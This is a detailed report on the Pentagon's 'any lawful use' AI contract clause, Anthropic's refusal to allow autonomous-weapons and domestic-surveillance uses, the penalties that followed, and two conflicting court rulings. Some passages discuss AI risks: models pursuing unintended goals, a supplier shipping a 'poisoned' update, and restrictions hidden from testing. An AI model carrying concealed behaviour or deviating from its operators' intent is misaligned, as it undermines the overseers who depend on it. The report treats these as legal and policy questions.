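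No federal statute bans autonomous weapons as a class. The law of war applies to them as it does to other weapons, so attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Defense One interpreted "any lawful use" to mean that AI only has to meet the legal standard that applies to force in general.

The Pentagon has a more specific rule in Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", last revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and what counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation.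 Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Directive 3000.09 is also a weak basis for a supplier's objection because it is a policy that the Pentagon can change. A use that violates the directive may still be lawful, so if a contract permits any lawful use and does not mention the directive, a supplier would have trouble arguing that the violation breached the contract. Naming the directive would help only if the contract also specified which version applies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered Hegseth on June 5, 2026, to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year. The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met it.

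Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026) that modest changes were feasible in 90 days but a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly. Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden administration's policies, thought it made sense to update the directive as the technology changed.

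A military unit might want a frontier model to control a group of drones. After launch, the drones would search a defined area for enemy armored vehicles and attack any they found, without a person approving each strike. If the supplier's contract prohibits lethal autonomous warfare, as Anthropic's did, the unit may not use the model for this, even if the Pentagon's lawyers have approved the attack and few civilians are in the area.

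Under an "any lawful use" clause, the unit may go ahead if the attack complies with the law of war. Its lawyers would have to ask, for example, whether the drones can tell an armored vehicle from a school bus. The Pentagon's own rules might also require a senior review, but a later defense secretary could drop that requirement without any change to the contract. The named prohibition would still rule out the mission.

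The prohibition also has a drawback. If trials showed that the drones hit fewer civilians than human crews did, the prohibition would still apply until the supplier agreed to lift it, and the supplier might not have seen any of the classified results. The two kinds of contract differ in who decides when the technology is good enough, which is what Hegseth and Anthropic's leaders disagreed about in February.

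### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that no single private company should control "the rules and the policies of the United States military" (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). On this view, officers answer through the chain of command to an elected president, and a supplier should not be able to veto an operation they have lawfully ordered.

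Commanders also want to know in advance what they can use, so that they don't build a plan around a model and discover halfway through that the supplier interprets its terms differently. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because each has its own policy and may revise it. If every contract had the same clause, officers could apply one rule to every model, and program managers could replace one model with another without redrafting the permissions.

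Trump gave another reason in NSPM-11, writing that personnel needed "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most." *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet released with the order, also blamed the Biden administration's policy for dependence on single vendors. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the order had less to do with the Anthropic lawsuits than with this dependence. Shanahan said there was "absolutely no question" that the order came from the Anthropic dispute. Both may be right, since the dispute showed the Pentagon how much it relied on one company's model.

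The worry about availability is a good reason for the Pentagon to have a second supplier and to prevent any supplier from switching off a system remotely. It is a weaker reason to remove a ban on two uses, particularly since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban. Predictability is a better argument for the clause, given the dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed an overseas operation. A precise list of forbidden uses would reduce such uncertainty, but nobody can draft one that covers every situation in a war.

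### The July deadline and later guidance

*Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Inside Government Contracts, February 2026) described the wording of the clause as "not yet publicly released." The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard text since then, or announced that it met the July 8 deadline. Any final wording is therefore unknown outside the government and its suppliers.

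The Pentagon got the permission from large suppliers before the deadline. By early May, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their technology on classified networks, according to Claw Times, a news aggregator that credited The Guardian. The Pentagon reached those agreements company by company, so they are not evidence that a uniform clause exists or that officials have added one to the many smaller contracts Hegseth's order covered, such as those for office software with an AI assistant.

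GSA published drafts of its AI contract clause and changed the wording after criticism. It released a revised clause in June and took comments until August 3 (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group, welcomed GSA's decision to drop a requirement that AI systems generate outputs for "all lawful purposes." GSA incorporated some of the comments and issued the clause for new contracts on October 1 (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), and it took effect on October 19 (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The Pentagon has not published a draft, so outside groups have had no comparable chance to object to specific wording.

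NSPM-11, the most important later guidance, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. In it, Trump directed agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. To comply, a supplier would have to give up any remote off switch and stop making unannounced updates. The memorandum does not include the phrase "any lawful use", and it is less clear whether a supplier would also have to give up its usage policy. A customer's promise to follow the policy does not physically block anything, but a contractual right to stop supplying the model after a breach might count as a power to block its use.

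Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. The order covers subcontractors too, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through an integrator. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. Tillipman said in June that she was waiting to see how the government would write the power to end contracts into a clause. Nand Mulchandani, a former CIA chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that the order guides the officials who negotiate, but that the outcome "depends on the contract you write."

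NSPM-11 puts more weight on reliability than Hegseth did in January, when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In it, Trump required agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, which he defined as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions." The reliability hypothesis predicts this kind of language. But the order sets no failure rate, so a supplier will face a definite standard only if an agency writes one into its contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) advised suppliers to expect agencies to turn the order's principles into contract requirements.

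The contract language that Tenaglia circulated in October covers truthfulness and neutrality, and Harper describes it without mentioning an "any lawful use" clause. Companies preparing a bid can look up the Pentagon's suggested terms on ideological bias, but they may not see its terms on lawful use until they begin negotiating.

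## Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

Anthropic first faced the "any lawful use" demand in fall 2025, in talks about offering Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In its appeal brief, Anthropic dates the demand to September and says that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions without objection when it began using Claude Gov. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given the company a Top Secret clearance with those restrictions in place, after 18 months of vetting.

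Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael argued about those two restrictions by email and traded draft contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help move the Pentagon to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

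### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Some of Anthropic's reasons were technical. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model was not safe for either use. A language model can repeat mistaken judgments from its training data or pursue goals its developers did not intend, and these failures are more dangerous when it acts with little human supervision. In an autonomous weapon, such a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. In surveillance, Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." On January 15, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that it was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

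Anthropic also had reasons of principle for refusing. It believed that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a contract limited only by the law could allow programs that the company thought nobody should run. In a January essay, Amodei called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and discussed both surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company told the district court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values."

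Anthropic's case against using Claude in autonomous weapons is largely technical, so good enough trial results would remove much of it. Better performance would not answer the company's main objection to mass surveillance, because a model that analyzes millions of people's records more accurately is a more powerful surveillance tool. The Pentagon could therefore have tried to meet the weapons objection with tests and acceptance criteria, but it would have had to accept some limit beyond existing law to meet the surveillance objection.

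Anthropic's mix of technical and political reasons also made its position harder for the Pentagon to interpret. A military customer can respect a manufacturer's warning that a product is unfit for a particular job. It has more reason to worry when the manufacturer also has political views about the job, because the manufacturer may still refuse even if test results improve.

### The Pentagon's case

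Michael told CBS News on February 26 that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). "At some level," he added, "you have to trust your military." The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon also denied planning to use Claude for either purpose.

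If the Pentagon wanted neither of the uses Anthropic prohibited, the limits would have had little practical effect, and the Pentagon's objection would have been to letting a supplier set them. But Michael overstated the existing protections, because Directive 3000.09 allows some autonomous weapons.

The two sides may also have disagreed about actual surveillance work. One anonymous source told Axios that the deal Michael offered on February 27 would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and personal financial information bought from data brokers (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). If this account is accurate, the Pentagon could truthfully deny planning "mass surveillance" while wanting to do something Anthropic would have called mass surveillance.

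Michael set out the government's formal case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their penalties. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat". He blamed Anthropic's contract terms, a demand to approve operations, its conduct in the press, and its questions about a military operation.

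The complaint about contract terms was accurate in that Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law. Michael described this as an attempt to gain an "operational veto". Any such veto would have depended on the Pentagon and its contractors honoring the agreement.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a December 4 meeting where, by his account, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role, and the district court found no evidence that it sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

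Both sides could be describing the same offer. Anthropic may have proposed exceptions to make its terms more flexible, while the Pentagon may have pictured an officer calling a software company for approval during a battle. A commander would have good reason to reject that procedure. A ban with no exceptions would have given Anthropic less of a role in operations, because the company would have had nothing to approve.

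Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner". Amodei had discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in the January essay and in a New York Times interview on February 12. But news reports about the negotiations also quoted Hegseth, who said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise" in their emails, and their private exchanges remained polite. Michael later cited a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon were "safety theater". The article about that message was dated March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so the article could not have been a reason for the designation.

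Michael's memorandum also cited technical dangers, saying that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced", and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation. In a declaration on March 17, he called such interference "reasonably likely". In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers have since said that the Pentagon fears Anthropic could deliver a "poisoned" update, and that access to a deployed model is not its "true concern".

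The later version of the argument is stronger, since Anthropic does have influence before delivery. But according to the district court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon kept buying opaque models from other companies, so opacity cannot explain why it excluded Claude. The government said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, and most of its reasons concerned the company's terms and public statements.

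### The question about Venezuela

The last item in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" at a time of active military operations. In his March 17 declaration, he said that an Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational support software. The district court's order does not name the company or the operation. Press reports identified the company as Palantir and the operation as the US intervention in Venezuela in January 2026, in which the military had reportedly used Claude.

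Michael said the executive had questioned whether the use was proper, even though Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" it. He took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with a future operation and that the Pentagon therefore could not count on the company.

Anthropic denied that it had objected to the use of its tools in that operation. Before the government imposed any penalties, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no problem with that use. In a public statement on February 26, he wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to restrict its technology "in an ad hoc manner."

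These accounts differ mainly in how they interpret the events. Michael has not identified anything that Anthropic did to stop the use, and the government does not dispute that Amodei gave his assurance. The record does not show whether the executive was asking about the contract, the legality or morality of the operation, or Claude's ability to do the work. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model might ask a partner about that use for ordinary reasons, such as to learn whether the model worked.

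Even so, the Pentagon had reason to be concerned. It learned of the question through another contractor while it was negotiating with Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on military use. The D.C. Circuit later treated the uncertainty as a real operational problem. The Pentagon could reasonably have asked Anthropic to promise in writing that it would not review individual operations. But the question alone is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product.

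### The February ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24, after negotiators had been exchanging drafts for more than two months. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he would love to work with Anthropic. He also said the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth did not call the company's models unsafe or insecure. The government has not disputed her account.

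Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on national security grounds. He would also bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private production for national defense.

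The government's threats to compel Anthropic and to exclude it look contradictory, because carrying out both would mean treating Claude as essential to national security and also as dangerous. Anthropic called the combination paradoxical, and the district court counted it among the signs that officials did not genuinely fear sabotage.

The two threats are consistent if Hegseth's aim was to end Anthropic's control over the terms of use. The Pentagon would either compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits or exclude the company and use a model that came without them. The Pentagon could value Claude and still distrust Anthropic, but compulsion makes little sense as protection against a hostile supplier. If Anthropic's leaders were likely to sabotage Claude, forcing them to provide it would give them another reason to do so, and the Pentagon would still depend on them to train each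 new version. The threats made sense as bargaining pressure, but they don't fit the danger that Michael described the following week.

On February 26, Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access that Hegseth wanted. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and that it could choose its own contractors. He also repeated both kinds of objection, that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values and that some are beyond what the technology can "safely and reliably do".

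### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency," with civil and criminal consequences, if the company did not help during that period.

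Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations. According to the source who spoke to Axios, Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as the post went up.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies, with a six-month phase-out for some |
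| February 27 | Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic | All military contractors, suppliers and partners |
| March 3 | Designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code | Pentagon national security systems, including work as a subcontractor |
| March 3 | Designation under section 4713 of title 41 | Pentagon purchases of software and information technology covered by the statute, including work as a subcontractor |
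| March 5 | Order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days | All Pentagon systems and networks, and defense contractors' work for the Pentagon |

Civilian agencies acted quickly. On the same day, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. An instruction went out at the State Department "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access the following week, and the agency that manages the nuclear weapons stockpile issued stop-work orders. The regulator of the housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also announced it would stop using Claude. These agencies had not been parties to the dispute, and most had no plausible use for an autonomous weapon.

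Hegseth's ban on contractors was the broadest measure. As he worded it, a company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have to give up either the Army's business or Claude. Anthropic rejected his claim that he could impose such a ban and said that evening that it would challenge any designation in court.

The two designations, which Anthropic learned of on March 4, had a narrower reach but a firmer basis in procurement law. Only the Pentagon can use Section 3252, which covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command of forces and weapons. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on technology supply chains, and a designation under it could also lead an interagency council to recommend excluding the supplier from the rest of the government. Both statutes concern the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a system.

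Congress passed the 2018 law with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in mind. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, the government had never publicly used section 4713 before.

The talks continued after Hegseth signed the designations. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letters later that day. Michael may have expected to withdraw the designations once Anthropic signed, which would again make them bargaining tools. If he had believed Anthropic was preparing to sabotage military systems, he probably would not have been close to a new contract with it.

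The next day, the Pentagon said in a statement carried by Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) that it had told Anthropic the company and its products were a supply chain risk "effective immediately". Trump told Politico that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs". Amodei said the company's priority was making sure troops did not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations."

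Other parts of the government soon resumed discussions with Anthropic. In April, the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on it. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model, according to news reports. Officials evidently did not all consider Anthropic's products too dangerous to use. Michael's fears may still have been sincere, because agencies can disagree and a powerful cybersecurity tool may be worth some risk.

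### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in a memorandum, which the district court dates to March 5 and Anthropic dates to March 6. Every part of the department had 180 days to remove the products from its systems, networks and approved product lists. Contracting officers had to write the restriction into current and future contracts. Anthropic says Hegseth also canceled its direct agreement with the Pentagon.

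Six months was a long time to keep using software from a supplier that Michael had called hostile. His original warning, that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, would have justified removing it at once. His later argument about new versions fits the delay better, because the Pentagon could keep using models it had already tested and refuse updates. Removing Claude abruptly could also have disrupted operations, because Palantir and other contractors had built it into their products.

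An injunction in March suspended some of the penalties but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the removal continued. On September 3, a week after the district court ruled against the government, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The D.C. Circuit upheld the blacklisting on September 25 (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

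The Pentagon missed its 180-day target, which fell at the start of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's estimate on September 10 that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. Michael said that Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military software that grew out of Project Maven, had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, because the leading model could change from month to month.

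Michael said the transition had "been great". He told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and had found Grok "way faster" than both. Michael had reason to present the transition favorably, and he gave no error rates. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less satisfied with GenAI.mil, and said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. That official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model was better.

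The removal is good evidence for the permissiveness hypothesis. Anthropic says Pentagon officials had described Claude as "far and away the best" model, yet the department spent about seven months replacing it after the company refused to change two contract terms. The Pentagon chose looser terms over a model its own staff admired. Personal and political hostility probably made the penalties more severe, so the case is a less reliable guide to how the Pentagon would treat a supplier that refused quietly.

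On October 5, the BBC reported the Pentagon's statement that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven Smart System.

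## What the courts have allowed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the government on March 9, 2026. It won one in August and lost the other in September. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but a court has ruled the wider penalties unlawful.

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth designated it under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to a designation under section 4713 of title 41. Anthropic challenged the other designation, under section 3252 of title 10, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where it also challenged Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

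### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress passed what became section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack. The law defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Pentagon instructions from 2012, which the district court quoted, described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

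The 2018 law that contains section 4713 has a similar list, but the risk can come from "any person", and the last item is to "otherwise manipulate" a product. The aim or effect can be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works. This wording covers a saboteur, and arguably also a supplier that openly trains its model to decline certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on whether it could cover such a supplier.

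Under either statute, the defense secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires him to tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Under section 4713, he must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before he decides, but he can postpone both if the need is urgent.

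Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in the California case on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

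In early June, the Pentagon reconsidered and upheld its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to a government filing reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner. The D.C. Circuit later joined the company's second petition to its first.

### Judge Lin's ruling

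Lin decided the California case on August 27, on the written record and without a trial.

#### Retaliation for speech

Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. It argued that the case was a contract dispute that involved no speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly.

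Lin disagreed on both points. Amodei had been arguing in public about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and weapons, and she held that such speech remains protected during contract talks. On motive, she relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had faulted the company in his memorandum for choosing to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon. Officials had praised Claude during the two years Anthropic's limits were in place, and she found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.

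This is good evidence that the company's public statements angered officials, but weaker evidence that they would have tolerated a quiet refusal. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied the threat to the contract term. Lin's answer drew on a later filing in which the government said the Pentagon feared secret changes to future models regardless of its contractual rights. She took this as a concession that signing would not have protected Anthropic. That inference is awkward because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered signing as a way to avoid the designation.

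Courts usually give the government more leeway over its own employees and contractors than over the general public. Lin held that this leeway did not apply because the penalties went far beyond ending a contract. She also held that Anthropic would win even if the leeway applied. She reported that the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

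#### Denial of due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and some kind of hearing before it takes away a protected interest. Lin found that Anthropic had such an interest because the government had both officially labeled it an "adversary" and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual case against it only through the lawsuit. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin thought the late notice mattered because the company could have explained beforehand that it had no means of doing so. The Pentagon decides when to install future models, so she saw no emergency that justified acting before hearing from the company.

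Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. That court had ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", because the company was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. Lin saw no principled reason to treat a designation under section 3252 differently.

#### Action beyond the statute

The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume Hegseth had not meant it literally. She declined because he had stated it without qualification and never withdrawn it.

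She also found that the formal designation did not fit section 3252. In her reading, Congress was worried about covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and a supplier does not become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth told Congress in his notices that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he did not discuss any.

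Finally, Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael's memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and the government changed its account of the danger during the case. The Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit found wrongdoing.

Lin ruled separately that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, which Lin found the company had barely argued. It also lost some claims against agencies, such as NASA, that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

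#### The Pentagon's freedom to choose

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. But she wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The remedies also do not stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with the company. She noted that ordinary procurement rules let agencies exclude a company as a subcontractor, generally after giving it notice.

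Even under the ruling most favorable to suppliers, the Pentagon can ask for an "any lawful use" clause and buy elsewhere if a company refuses. Lin objected to what officials did beyond that.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 to uphold the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their questions in May had suggested they would vote this way. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao as calling the technology "a fundamental black box."

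#### What counts as manipulation

Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at hostile states and other bad actors, so it covered only companies with ill intent. The majority held that the statute requires no bad motive. The judges defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

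Under those definitions, the majority reasons that Anthropic, by training Claude to decline some tasks, is controlling the product's design so as to deny a function to its user. The majority considers it irrelevant that Anthropic's reasons are honest or that everyone knows about the restriction, because the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

The text gives this reading some support, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, and could have written "maliciously manipulate" as well. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it.

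#### Remote access and future versions

Anthropic cannot access a model after it is deployed, which badly weakened the government's case in California. This weakens the D.C. Circuit's reasoning much less, because that reasoning concerns restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. Anthropic trains each replacement anew and can change the model's behavior each time, and the Pentagon has to keep accepting new models from the company if it wants to stay current.

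The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that this was a risk. It cited the restrictions built into Claude, the government tasks they had blocked and the dispute over an overseas operation. It also held that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security assessments.

Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon can test a new model and keep the old one if it dislikes the result. She treated that testing as adequate because the government had offered no evidence to the contrary, so her finding rests on the record in one lawsuit. Neither side's evidence settled whether tests could catch a deliberately hidden restriction.

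#### Speech and notice

The D.C. Circuit rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI. It rejected the due process claim because, it said, the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them.

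#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson joined the April order that left the designation in force but dissented from the final ruling. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow, and she concluded that the company's conduct did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Citing the statute's text and legislative history, she argued that Congress meant to address "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means."

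Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's definition, which she called "sterilized". Under it, as CCIA quotes her, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This is a serious problem for the majority because the statute is about the chance that someone may interfere with a product, which fits badly with a restriction that the supplier has announced in writing and the buyer can accept or reject.

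Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon must still show that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. But those requirements will protect suppliers only if judges examine the Pentagon's reasons closely, and the majority favored deference.

### The same facts in two courts

| Issue | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
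| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert, hostile acts | Control over the product, whatever the motive |
| Reason for the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | Had to come before the penalty | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

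The statutes' different wording explains part of the split. Lin could be right that Anthropic is not an "adversary," and the D.C. Circuit could also be right that it is a "person" who can "manipulate" a product. If so, Congress gave the Pentagon a broader power in 2018 than in 2010.

The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to agencies that had nothing to do with defense and a boycott that the government did not defend, both of which make retaliation easier to infer. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, for which a military reason is more plausible.

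Some of the disagreement is about what happened. The D.C. Circuit saw a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation, but Lin saw a single comment that led to no action. The judges also differed over refused prompts. In California, the government repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

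The evidence on motive probably supports each ruling in part. Anthropic's refusal of the clause seems to have been enough to get it removed from Pentagon systems, since Hegseth had said in advance that it would be. The insults and the government-wide ban are hard to explain without the company's public criticism. The legal test is whether officials would have acted the same way without the speech, and the answer may differ between penalties.

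### What a company risks by refusing

A company that rejects an "any lawful use" clause can lose the contract, and neither court suggested otherwise. Since September, it has also risked exclusion under section 4713, which can stop it from selling directly to the Pentagon and other contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. A developer that sells through integrators may lose more revenue from the restriction on contractors than from the ban on direct sales. Anthropic estimated in the California court that the full set of penalties, including the wider bans, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

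The exclusion does not extend to a contractor's other business, because section 4713 covers only subcontracts for the agency's work.

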